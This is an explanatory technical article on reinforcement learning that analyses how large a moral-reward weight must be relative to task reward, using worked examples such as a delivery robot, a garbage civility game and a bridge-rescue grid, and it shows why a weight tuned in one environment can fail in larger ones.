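# Weighting moral reward against task reward, and why a tuned weight fails in larger environments

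## Moral reward, task reward and the weight between them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated road or a warehouse. At each step it observes a state (where it is and what is near it), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Nobody shows the agent the right action, and training instead adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, towards actions that have brought more reward.

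One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent tries to make the return of an episode as large as possible, and the return is the sum of the rewards, in which later ones usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value if γ is 0.99 and for almost nothing if γ is 0.9. Episode length and discount factor together set the horizon, the number of future steps that affect the agent's choice.

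A delivery robot in an office building might earn 20 points for delivering a parcel and lose 1 point for every second it takes. A crowded corridor takes 10 seconds if the robot pushes past two people, and an empty corridor takes 16. Without discounting, the crowded corridor gives a return of 10 and the empty one 4. The reward includes no penalty for pushing people, so a well-trained robot takes the crowded corridor and pushes.

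The usual repair is a second reward. The points for speed and delivery become the task reward, and a separate moral reward penalises wrong acts or pays for good ones: here, −1 for each person the robot pushes. To train on both at once, the designer adds them:

R = R_task + w · R_moral

The factor w is the moral weight. At w = 1, the crowded corridor is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot chooses it over the empty corridor, which is worth 4. At w = 5, the crowded corridor is worth 0, and the robot takes the empty one. The two corridors are worth the same at w = 3, the break-even weight for this building.

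So w works as an exchange rate. At w = 5, one push lowers the total reward as much as five seconds of delay, and someone has to decide that five is the right number. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that moral objectives typically have no common scale, which makes any reward that combines several of them "scale-sensitive". For example, if the robot's owner doubles all the task points, the job stays the same, but the robot at w = 5 goes back to pushing, because pushing now scores 10 points and not pushing scores 8. A designer can also keep the two rewards as a pair and combine their returns into a single number only at the end. This step is called scalarisation, and the weighted sum is its simplest, linear case.

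The agent compares the total reward of whole routes, so a push that looks bad on its own can still be part of the better route. Designers easily overlook this. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing reward functions and found that they typically judged how good each action was in each state, although the algorithm maximises cumulative reward.

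### Where moral rewards come from

In the simplest case, a programmer sets the moral and task rewards by hand. The code of *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas on small grids, gives +100 for first reaching a landmark, −100 at the moment an agent comes to harm and −0.1 for an ordinary step, and the user can change all of these. By default, one harm carries the same penalty as a thousand steps, but this ratio hardly matters on a small grid, where no sensible detour is that long. In *ME* (2025), Rigley, Chapman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of choosing such numbers with a medical delivery drone that loses 10 points for each minute of delay. They ask why the penalty should be 10 rather than 50, and whether it will work elsewhere. They also cite a survey of self-driving research in which the penalty for a collision ranged from −10 to −1000 across papers.

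A moral reward can also be based on a rule. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) gives the example of an agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The agent loses ξ points whenever it betrays a partner who cooperated in the previous round. If that penalty is its only reward, any positive ξ leads to the same best policy. The size of ξ matters once the designer adds the game's own points, which are 4 for betraying a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one.

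A trained model can also supply the score. This may be a classifier that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, or a reward model like the one Tennant and colleagues describe in Constitutional AI, a method for training language models. In that method, other language models, each with a written principle in its prompt, compare outputs, and the reward model is trained on these comparisons.

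The remaining source is human behaviour. An early example is the "ethics shaping" of Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They reason that no designer can list every ethical situation in advance, but most people behave decently in whatever they do. From a record of human actions, they estimate how likely a person is to take each action in each state, and compare this with the agent's own probabilities. If the agent favours an action that people almost never take, it loses reward. If it neglects an action that people nearly always take, that action earns a bonus. Otherwise, only the task reward applies. The size of the penalty or bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, multiplied by a scale factor, cₙ for penalties and cₚ for bonuses. These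 two factors serve as the moral weight.

In Wu and Lin's first experiment, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk, with 20 points for the milk and −1 for every other step. Sixteen babies sit in the room, five of them crying. Moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, and moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it. With shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, more even than the "humans" in the data. Those humans were a random walk that obeyed the ethical rules with probability 0.95, so the experiment is weak evidence about real human records. The grid also has 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, so the robot could avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones with little or no delay. In a driving task, where the car had to change lanes to pick up stranded elderly people, the shaped agent did slightly worse on task reward. Wu and Lin report the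 best results over learning rates, discount factors and both scale factors, cₙ and cₚ. That is a fair way to show what the method can do, but it means the scale factors were tuned for the conditions under which they were scored.

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure the weight, w, instead of tuning it. Their agents choose between a safe payoff and a lottery on behalf of themselves and a partner. An agent that picks the lottery loses w times the partner's shortfall, the amount by which the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average. The agents chose the safe option 10% of the time at w = 0, 15% at 0.5, 40% at 1 and 46% at 1.118, close to the 48% of human players in the same kind of task. The value 1.118 comes from 40 people's happiness ratings. It is how much more their happiness dropped after a partner's loss when they had made the choice than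 when the partner had.

The sweep over w usefully shows how much behaviour can depend on it, though each value rests on a single training run. The claim to have measured the right value is weak. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39 and a one-sided p-value of 0.44, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is also in points of happiness per bad outcome, whereas w in the reward multiplies a loss of payoff, and the derivation does not connect the two units. Mehta and Shah treat the estimate as a prior and limit their claim to environments that closely match the human task.

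### How common the added reward is

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents published before January 2024. They found 605 results and kept 62 or 48 papers (their text gives both counts). When they sorted the papers by the part of the algorithm each one changes, 22 fell under the reward function, 8 under the policy, 3 under the value function and 2 under the objective function, with a few papers in more than one group. Not all of the 22 add a separate moral term to a task reward, but the reviewers see this as a trend, which they label "Ethical RL is Multi-Objective RL". Only three papers came under constrained or safe reinforcement learning, where the designer sets a limit on violations instead of penalising them.

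The review also found that research teams rarely share test environments. One team has an agent play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts, and another has it carry rubbish to a bin instead of throwing it at others. Each team usually compares its agent with one that has no ethics. This comparison can show that a moral reward helps in the environment it was designed for, but not how well the same reward values would work in another team's environment.

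### Two kinds of transfer

"Transfer" can mean two things. In weight transfer, a designer takes a weight tuned in one environment and uses it to train a new agent in another. In policy transfer, the designer moves the trained agent to the new environment and lets it act without further training. A robot that learned to walk around people in one building may well keep doing so in the next, even if a new robot trained there with the same weight would learn to push them.

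*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives an example of weight transfer, although its added reward is not a moral one. An automatic search used a set of training tasks to choose twelve parameters for a reward based on internal drives. Agents that then trained with this reward on a task outside the search solved it in 4 of 20 runs. Agents trained with a reference reward solved it in all 20, but that reward was hand-coded for events in this task (picking up the key, opening the locked door), so the gap partly reflects that help.

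Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned language models with moral rewards on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then had them play four other two-player games with two actions each. They found some evidence that the moral policy carried over. The models also picked up an unwanted tendency to answer unrelated but similarly formatted questions with the action words from the game. The test does not show whether training a model on any of the four other games would have required a different ξ.

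An experiment usually tests either whether a trained agent's behaviour transfers to a new environment or whether the weight does, and success in one is poor evidence about the other. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) list among the challenges of training from human feedback that an agent's moral behaviour "cannot be reproduced in new environments", which most naturally refers to the trained agent. This section mainly concerns weight transfer, because a designer who trains agents for many environments has to choose the weight before there is any behaviour to inspect.

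### From a small grid to a larger world

Designers tune the weight on gridworlds because tuning means retraining the agent many times, and agents train quickly in small worlds. The milk robot's state is only its position, so with 100 squares and four actions it has 400 values to learn. Rigley and colleagues ran 90 experiments of up to 35,000 trials each on 20-by-20 grids, using one six-core processor. In a world this small, the designer can also see the agent's whole route and adjust the penalty if the route looks wrong. Even so, Rigley and colleagues cite an average of four attempts for experts working on a 4-by-4 grid.

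A designer working on a small grid cannot see how much margin the chosen weight leaves. In the robot's building, every weight above 3 produces the same route, so a robot with a weight of 4 and one with a weight of 400 behave identically there. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes the general problem that several reward functions can all produce the right behaviour in the training environments while only some of them do well in the test environments. Booth and colleagues likewise found that reward functions experts had designed by trial and error were overfitted to the conditions of the design process.

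Reward values tuned for one mission can fail to suit another even when the grids are the same size. Rigley and colleagues had one programmer tune rewards by hand for three drone missions. Over a game reserve, the best setting was −50 for disturbing wildlife and +10 for reaching the goal. Over a disaster area, it was +10 for passing a hard-hit spot and +100 for the goal. The ethical term was therefore five times the size of the goal reward in the first mission and a tenth of it in the second. Rigley and colleagues propose replacing the hand-set ethical values with formulas from the relevant field, such as a predator–prey model for the reserve. With these formulas, the drone disturbed no wildlife on any of five grids, whereas with the hand-set rewards it often did. In the disaster mission, the formulas did better than the average hand-set reward on most grids, but did not always beat the best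 one. The programmer still had to choose the reward for reaching the goal, which was +50 in every mission.

In a larger setting, a delivery may be worth 500 points instead of 20. The working day may contain hundreds of corridors, so small time savings add up within one episode. There may be new ways to save time, such as blocking a lift or cutting through a hospital ward, and other robots may compete for the same corridors. Information also gets worse, since a robot that cannot see round a corner does not know whom it is about to hit. Tennant and colleagues note that in games with many players, an agent may be unable to tell from its own payoff what another agent did.

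Instead of using a weight, a designer can limit the number of pushes, or rank moral return first and use task return only to break ties. Neither method needs an exchange rate between the two rewards. But the limit is also a number set in one environment, and a ranking often includes a threshold for how much moral return is enough. With any of these methods, the designer has to ask which numbers set in one environment keep their meaning in another.

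## How large the moral weight must be

The delivery robot gains 6 points of task return and loses 2 points of moral return by pushing through the crowd, so its break-even weight is 6/2 = 3.

The same calculation works for any pair of policies. Let T* and M* be the task return and moral return of the morally required policy, and T and M those of a less moral one, so that M is below M*. The required policy comes out ahead if

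T* + w · M* > T + w · M

which rearranges to

w > (T − T*) / (M* − M)

The top of the fraction is the task return the agent gains by behaving worse, and the bottom is the moral return it loses. The weight has to exceed this ratio for every less moral policy, so the break-even weight is the largest of the ratios:

break-even w = max (T − T*) / (M* − M), over all policies with M < M*

The required weight depends on the highest ratio of task points gained to harm done, which often doesn't come from the most harmful policy. A policy that gains 50 task points by doing 20 points of harm has a ratio of 2.5, while one that gains 4 task points by doing half a point of harm has a ratio of 8.

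Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, gives an example with two policies. An agent earns 10 for arriving quickly and 5 for arriving late. It also earns 1 moral point if it takes some garbage to a bin, which makes it late, and loses 1 if it throws the garbage at someone, which lets it arrive quickly. For the agent to prefer the bin, the moral weight must exceed (10 − 5) / (1 − (−1)) = 2.5. He stresses that the designer can compute this weight and need not tune it by experiment. That is easy with two policies, but the milk robot of Wu and Lin has four actions on each of 100 squares, which allows 4¹⁰⁰ policies, too many to check one by one.

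### The convex hull

Most of those policies do not matter. For a given policy, the total T + w · M is a straight line in w, with value T at w = 0 and slope M. At any weight, the agent prefers the policy whose line is highest, and many lines are never highest. The policies whose lines are highest for at least one weight form the convex hull. The name comes from plotting each policy as a point (T, M), where these policies are corners on the outer edge of the cloud of points.

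A policy can be a sensible compromise without being on the hull. Suppose the robot had a third route that took 14 seconds and pushed one person, for a task return of 6 and a moral return of −1. This route beats the crowded corridor on moral return and the empty one on task return. But its total, 6 − w, exceeds the empty corridor's 4 only when w is below 2, and the crowded corridor's 10 − 2w only when w is above 4, so no weight makes the robot choose it.

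Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, use the hull to compute the break-even weight in three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull. They use Convex Hull Value Iteration, an algorithm from 2008. Ordinary value iteration finds the best return available from each state by working backwards from the states that can follow it. The hull version keeps a set of (task, moral) pairs for each state and drops the pairs that no weight would make best.
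2. Take the two pairs on the hull with the highest and second-highest moral return.
3. Find the weight at which their totals are equal, and choose a slightly larger one.

Two pairs are enough because lines with steeper slopes take over in order as w grows. The most moral policy has the steepest slope, so it takes over last, from the hull policy with the second-highest moral return. The first step is still necessary because a policy off the hull may have a nearly perfect moral return and a terrible task return, and comparing the required policy with it would give a weight that is too low.

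Computing the hull is the slowest step. According to Rodríguez Soto, it takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration, where n is the number of policies on the hull.

### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues apply the method to a small grid game. An agent on its way to a destination finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside at once, which may hit a second agent nearby, wait until the way is clear and then push the garbage aside, or take the garbage to a bin. Only the first agent learns, while the second follows a fixed routine with a 50% chance of standing still at the start.

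The task reward is 20 at the destination and −1 at every other step. The moral reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. Under their definition, an ethical policy has to do more than obey the norm against hitting: it must also earn as much praise as possible, which here means always using the bin. Three policies lie on the hull:

| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 6 | Total at w = 7.1 | Best when w is |
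|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 4.17 | 1.67 | 1.12 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.55 | 2.15 | 2.282 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 2.03 | 2.294 | above 7 |

The discount factor of 0.7 explains the returns. Three steps at −1 followed by the 20 points give −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67, the Unethical policy's task return. Five steps at −1 before the 20 points give 0.59, the Ethical policy's task return, and a bin reward that arrives after four steps gives its moral return of 0.7⁴ = 0.24. The Regimented pair is exactly halfway between the Ethical pair and (2.27, 0), the returns for a four-step trip without the bin. This policy apparently uses the bin in half the episodes and pushes the garbage harmlessly aside in the rest.

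The Unethical policy gains task return and loses moral return relative to the Ethical policy, in a ratio of (4.67 − 0.59) / (0.24 + 0.5) = 5.5. For the Regimented policy, which is harmless, the ratio is (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7. The break-even weight is the larger of the two, 7. It equals 1.68 / 0.24, because lengthening the trip from four steps to five lowers task return by 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68, and using the bin adds 0.24 in moral return.

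The switch from Unethical to Regimented comes at a weight of (4.67 − 1.43) / (0.12 + 0.5) = 5.2. A designer who only wants the agent not to hit anyone can therefore stop a little above 5.2, since raising the weight from there to 7 only serves to make the agent tidy as well. The break-even weight depends on both the environment and how much the designer counts as morally required.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight at 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action. The agent settled on the Ethical policy in under 1,500 episodes. Their description of this run once gives the weight as 0.71, and it gives the agent's moral return as 2.4 instead of 0.24. Both figures fit an earlier version of the game, reprinted in Rodríguez Soto's thesis, in which hitting and binning counted for 10 points each. A weight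 of 0.71 with 10-point moral rewards has the same effect as 7.1 with 1-point rewards. If the rewards were 1 point and the weight 0.71, the Unethical policy would score 4.32 and the Ethical policy only 0.76.

### When a sufficient weight exists

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also prove that if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy exists in it, some weight makes every optimal policy ethical and, among the ethical policies, best at the task. An unethical policy may have a better task return than the ethical ones, but its moral return is lower, so its lead shrinks steadily as w grows and eventually disappears. The designer sets w above the point where the last such lead disappears.

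The last step relies on the set of ratios being finite, because an infinite set may have no largest member. Suppose a delivery car gains x task points by driving x km/h over the limit and loses x² moral points. The ratio of gain to loss is x / x² = 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks. Whatever the weight w, the car does best by speeding by 1/(2w) km/h. If the car could choose only whole numbers of km/h, the break-even weight would be 1. Grid games also have discrete choices, but robots with continuous speeds and steering can have the same problem as the original car. For them, a larger weight may reduce violations without ever ending them.

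An ethical policy must break no norm and also earn the maximum praise, so one does not always exist. A robot that can reach an injured person only by pushing someone else over has no such policy. Raising w does not help, because w multiplies both the penalty for the push and the reward for the rescue. The robot's choice then depends on the relative sizes of that penalty and reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave such dilemmas aside. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

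The theorem is about optimal policies, so it covers a trained agent only if training finds the optimum. Q-learning with a table does so given enough training. Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, has no such guarantee, so Rodríguez Soto restricts his thesis to tables. Missing the optimum matters most just above the break-even weight. At w = 7.1, the Ethical policy beats the Regimented one by 0.012, about half a percent of the total, and a small error in estimated returns could make the Regimented policy look better. At w = 20, the margin is 1.56. The method is nevertheless designed to find the smallest sufficient weight, to keep the new environment as close as possible to the original.

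Even when all its conditions are met, the theorem gives a separate weight for each environment. No single weight works for all environments, because for any weight w, someone can build an environment in which a less moral policy gains more than w task points for each moral point it loses. To cover a family of environments with one weight, the designer would have to know the largest task gain and the smallest moral loss that any of them allows.

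### Two weights for one bridge

A single environment can also give more than one answer, depending on which states the designer counts. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) applied the method to a 7-by-7 grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge. An agent has to deliver a package from the north shore to the south. One person crosses the bridge, and the agent can knock them into the water by colliding with them. A second person walks along the south shore and falls in at a dangerous spot. Delivery earns 1 task point. The moral reward is +1 for getting everyone out of the water and −1 for pushing someone in.

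The computed weight was 0.53 when every episode began in the same initial state, and rose to 3.56 when Dargasz required ethical behaviour from every state. The formal method requires the higher weight because its inequality must hold in each state, although the worked civility example checks only the initial state.

The higher figure comes from a state in which the agent is one step from its destination and someone is in the water behind it. Delivering immediately earns a full point, while the rescue is many steps away. This example uses invented distances and a discount factor of 0.9. If the person is 10 steps back, the rescue reward counts for 0.35 and the postponed delivery, now 20 steps off, for 0.12. Turning back is better only if 0.35w + 0.12 is more than 1, so the moral weight w must exceed 2.5. If the agent instead starts 10 steps from its destination and a rescue on the way adds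 two steps, the delay lowers the value of delivery by 0.07 and the rescue reward counts for 0.31, so a weight of about 0.2 is enough.

At a weight of 1, the best policy in Dargasz's grid would pass every test that started in the usual place. But if the same agent started next to the destination with someone in the water, it would deliver the package instead of rescuing them. A designer who tuned the weight by watching complete episodes from a fixed start would not see this failure.

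Even 3.56 is an estimate, because Dargasz may have missed a state that needs a higher weight. The grid had too many states to list by hand, so she collected them through random resets and random moves. She also limits the method to deterministic environments, because the computation requires each action to lead to a single next state. The theorem itself has no such restriction, and the civility game includes a coin flip.

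Dargasz then compared a weighted agent with her reason-based agent, which ranks its obligations. The reason-based agent learns rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" from a program that acts as a moral judge. It also learned from the judge to put rescuing people above not pushing them. Both obligations come before the delivery. As soon as someone falls in, a separate rescue network takes control.

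In 1,000 test episodes, both agents always delivered the package. The reason-based agent had 631 episodes in which someone ended up in the water and made a rescue in all of them, but it pushed a person off the bridge 44 times, the same as the number of episodes in which its two obligations conflicted. The weighted agent had 874 episodes with someone in the water, made a rescue in all of them, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where the second person would fall, and went there to wait. The reason-based agent made fewer rescues because it reacted only after the fall and often finished its delivery before there was anyone to rescue.

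The weighted agent scored perfectly even though Dargasz reports training it at a weight of 3.45, slightly below the 3.56 she had computed. If neither number is an error, either the states that needed the extra weight were too rare to show up in 1,000 episodes, or the neural network did not learn the exact optimum.

Dargasz trained the rescue network on rescue reward alone, so its training did not reward a short wait to avoid a push. A ranked agent trained on both obligations together could have learned to wait, so the comparison does not show that weighting beats ranking. The weighted agent also relied on the exact timing of this one grid. The reason-based agent's priorities do not depend on such details, which Dargasz considers a strength.

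Dargasz also questions whether strict moral priority is the right target. In another version of the grid, a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent can go straight to them, or take a slightly longer route and deliver the package on the way. She thinks the detour would probably be permissible, but the agent trained with a moral weight of 2.39 goes straight to the person. Discounting gives an earlier rescue a higher moral return, and a weight above break-even lets any moral gain, however small, override the task. When the agent is placed beside its destination, it walks around it, probably because delivering the package would end the episode before the rescue.

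Small changes to the map also changed the computed weight. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, the weight rose from 1.95 to 2.2. In a version with two bridges, moving a stationary person from the left bridge to the right raised it from 1.95 to 2.49. She concludes that a designer has to recompute the weight for each version, but her experiments mostly test whether a trained policy transfers to a new map. She placed the agent trained for the first map in the second, where it made a rescue in only 61 of the 791 episodes in which someone was in the water. A new agent, trained at the new weight, succeeded in all 817 such episodes. She did not train a new agent on the second map at the old weight of 1.95. The computation implies that such an agent's best policy would go wrong in at least one state, but it doesn't show how often that state would come up. Reusing a higher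 weight on a map that needs a lower one is safe, since any weight above break-even is sufficient, and a weight of 2.5 would have worked for all four maps.

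## How reward size, horizon and new options change the weight needed

When Dargasz moved one person or one dangerous spot on a small grid, the break-even weight changed by less than a third. Bigger changes to an environment can move it much further. The break-even weight is the highest ratio of task return gained to moral return lost, so it rises when a violation yields more task return, when the moral loss from it shrinks, or when the agent finds a new violation that yields more. The calculations below are original unless a source is named, and many start from the three policies of the civility game.

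### Larger task rewards

Suppose a designer multiplies every task reward by k. Each policy's task return grows by the same factor and its moral return stays put, so

new break-even w = k × old break-even w

With k = 10, the break-even weight of the civility game goes from 7 to 70. An agent trained with the old weight of 7.1 faces these totals:

| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Total at w = 7.1 | Total at w = 71 |
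|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 46.7 | −0.5 | 43.2 | 11.2 |
| Regimented | 14.3 | 0.12 | 15.2 | 22.8 |
| Ethical | 5.9 | 0.24 | 7.6 | 22.9 |

At 7.1, the order of the three policies is the reverse of their order in the original game. The agent immediately throws the garbage aside and hits the other agent in half of the episodes, although the garbage, the bin and the other agent are in the same places as before.

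In practice, a designer is more likely to raise one reward than all of them. If each step still costs 1 point and only the reward at the destination changes, the break-even weight is

w = 1 + 0.3 × destination reward

Using the bin makes the agent arrive one step later. The extra step subtracts 1 point and, at a discount factor of 0.7, reduces the destination reward by 30%. The total loss is 7 points when the destination reward is 20 and 61 points when it is 200.

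### Longer horizons

Episode length matters most when a single violation has a lasting payoff. Imagine a warehouse robot that can disable a safety gate once, for a moral reward of −1, and then earns 1 extra task point in every step. Over N steps it gains

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

The moral loss is 1 however long the episode lasts, so this sum is also the break-even weight:

| Steps in the episode | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
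|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.99, a weight of 20 is more than enough in a 10-step test, but it fails in any episode of 23 steps or more. Discounting caps the required weight at 1 / (1 − γ), but there is no cap when returns are undiscounted, as in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026). That paper uses a fixed penalty of 10 per violation. If a designer simply added that penalty to the game reward, a violation would raise the total return whenever it brought in more than 10 extra points by the end of the episode.

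If the agent has to repeat the violation to keep the benefit, the length of the episode doesn't change the weight needed. Without discounting, the delivery robot's break-even weight is 3 whether there is one crowded corridor or a hundred, because each corridor adds the same gain and the same loss. In a longer episode, the acts to look for are those that keep earning task reward long after the harm is over, such as disabling a gate.

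The delay can also run the other way, with the gain now and the harm later. If the agent gains g at once and the harm follows after T steps, the agent discounts the penalty by γᵀ, so

w > g / γᵀ

For a gain of 1 and a delay of 50 steps, the weight has to exceed 1.7 at γ = 0.99 and 194 at γ = 0.9. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, derive the same exponential growth for control systems in general. They are concerned with states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but no action can prevent failure any more, like a car that is too close to a wall to brake. Apart from a small correction for the step into such a state, the penalty that they prove sufficient is

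(highest task return on the way to failure − lowest safe return) / γᵀ

where T is the longest that failure can take once it is unavoidable, and the lowest safe return is the best the agent can do without failing from the worst starting point. They conclude that a short-sighted agent can need an extremely large penalty.

A longer horizon can reduce the weight needed, as it does in the civility game. Recomputing the returns of the three policies at γ = 0.9 instead of 0.7 gives a break-even weight of about 3.6. The weight is smaller because the reward for using the bin, which is four steps away, now counts for more, and arriving a step late lowers the return by less.

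### New options

Adding another less moral policy to an environment can raise the break-even weight but never lower it, because the weight is a maximum over all such policies. Suppose a shortcut opens up in the original civility game for an agent that throws the garbage aside at once, so that it can earn a task return of 10 for the same moral return of −0.5. The new ratio is

(10 − 0.59) / (0.24 + 0.5) = 12.7

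At w = 7.1, the shortcut scores 6.45 and the Ethical policy scores 2.29, although the designer has not changed either reward. On a small grid, someone can spot such a shortcut by looking over the map, but in a large environment the agent may well find it first.

A new option that is slightly more moral can raise the weight needed even further. Suppose the agent can also sort the garbage for recycling, which raises its moral return from 0.24 to 0.25 and lowers its task return from 0.59 to −1. Under the definition that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use, sorting is now required, and the break-even weight rises to (0.59 + 1) / (0.25 − 0.24) = 159. An agent with a weight of 7.1 keeps using the ordinary bin, which few people would mind. The shortcut has a much lower break-even weight of 12.7, but it results in someone getting hit in half of the episodes. The gap between the old weight and the new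 break-even weight is therefore a poor guide to how badly the agent will behave.

### Rare harm

Many risky acts usually do no damage. If an act gains g and causes harm with probability p, and the moral reward is −1 only when the harm happens, the expected moral loss is p and

w > g / p

Say a robot gains 1 point by cutting a blind corner. If there is a person behind one corner in ten, the weight must exceed 10 to deter it, and if there is a person behind only one in 10,000, the weight must exceed 10,000. The designer could instead penalise cutting corners, and then any weight above 1 would be enough, but this works only for risky acts the designer has thought of in advance.

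Rare harm is also hard to learn from. A robot that cuts 10,000 such corners during training has a 37% chance of never hitting anyone. In that case it never receives the penalty, so the weight has no effect on what it learns.

Randomness in the environment can have a similar effect. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent estimated the penalty it needed from the highest and lowest returns it had predicted so far. The more likely the environment was to replace the agent's move with a random one, the larger the penalty the agent settled on. If even a careful agent sometimes slips into the lava, taking care may lower the risk by less, so the penalty has to be larger to make the care worthwhile.

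The effects of these changes multiply. At γ = 0.99, if a violation gains 1 point a step for 10 steps and does harm half of the time, the break-even weight is 19. If it gains 10 points a step for 1,000 steps and does harm one time in a hundred, the break-even weight is 100,000.

### When the weight is too high

Choosing a very large weight from the start does no harm in theory if the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure altogether. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in this case, every penalty above a sufficient size leads to the same best policies. But when every useful policy incurs some moral penalty, a large weight can make the agent give up its task.

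Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 points for a parcel and a moral reward of −0.1 for each step it spends within a metre of a person. A trip with n such steps is worth

20 − 0.1 × w × n

and staying on the charger is worth 0. At w = 5, a trip with 20 crowded steps scores 10, so the robot goes. In a hospital where the trip has 60 crowded steps it scores −10, so the robot never leaves the charger. The robot will only work there if w is below 3.3. If the same hospital also has a corridor where pushing people gains 10 task points for each moral point lost, the robot needs a weight above 10 to stop it from pushing, and no single weight gets the work done properly. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, saw a simulated running robot's return fall from about 2,990 to zero once they penalised motor effort at a fixed factor of 0.1.

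The robot gets the highest moral return by staying on the charger, so this is the "required" policy in the break-even formula, and a weight above break-even selects it as intended. The mistake is in the moral reward, which penalises ordinary closeness to people along with real harm.

Large weights also make training harder. In the lava grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties of up to 5 points and found that the agent took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty was large. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. For example, if w is 10,000 and the agent's estimate of the chance of harm is off by a tenth of a percentage point, its estimate of the total is off by 10 points, or half the reward for a parcel.

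Sometimes no weight reliably produces the behavior the designer wants. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one safe action and one risky action, where the designer will accept the risky one a tenth of the time. The agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so it may choose either action or mix them in any proportion.

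### When the same weight still works

A weight still works in a new environment if it is higher than every ratio there. If task and moral rewards both grow tenfold, every total grows tenfold and the agent makes the same choices. A bonus that every policy receives, such as 50 points for switching on, doesn't affect the agent's choices either, because it adds the same amount to every total. The weight also works for a longer day of separate temptations, like the hundred corridors, if none of them has a higher ratio than those in the test building.

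In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) seems to offer a stronger result, with punishments that work "regardless of their magnitude". The agent plays a version of Pac-Man in which it must not eat ghosts, although eating them raises its score. A theorem prover checks the agent's actions against a set of norms, and the agent receives a punishment for any action the norms forbid. Neufeld trained agents with the weighted sum of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues and with a method that ranks the moral objective first, and both methods produced the same policy.

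The claim is reasonable if the designer recomputes the weight. Only the product of punishment and weight matters, so recomputing the weight can offset any change in the punishment. This doesn't mean that a designer can keep the weight and change the punishment, or keep both and change the game.

### A safe upper bound

Computing the exact weight soon becomes impractical. When Dargasz went from a 7-by-7 grid to a 9-by-9 grid with three bridges and four people, the computation ran past her two-hour limit. A designer can avoid it by using a cruder number that is certain to be high enough:

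safe w = (highest task return − lowest task return) / smallest moral gap

The smallest moral gap is the least moral return that any less moral policy loses compared with the required policy. A less moral policy can gain at most the full range of task return and must lose at least the smallest moral gap, so the ratio of its task gain to its moral loss can't exceed the range divided by the gap.

In the civility game, task return ranges from −3.33, for an agent that never arrives, to 4.67, a difference of 8. An agent that reaches the bin one step late in half of the episodes loses only 0.036 in moral return. The bound is then at least 8 / 0.036, or about 220, while the true break-even weight is 7.

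Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a bound of the same kind for harms that end the episode:

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

Here the rewards are those for a single step, D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, and C is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the chance of a safe ending, which measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough than as giving the exact penalty needed. The paper presents it as exact, and says the best policy is always unsafe below it, but that cannot hold for every task, since an agent whose safest route is also its shortest will take it without any penalty.

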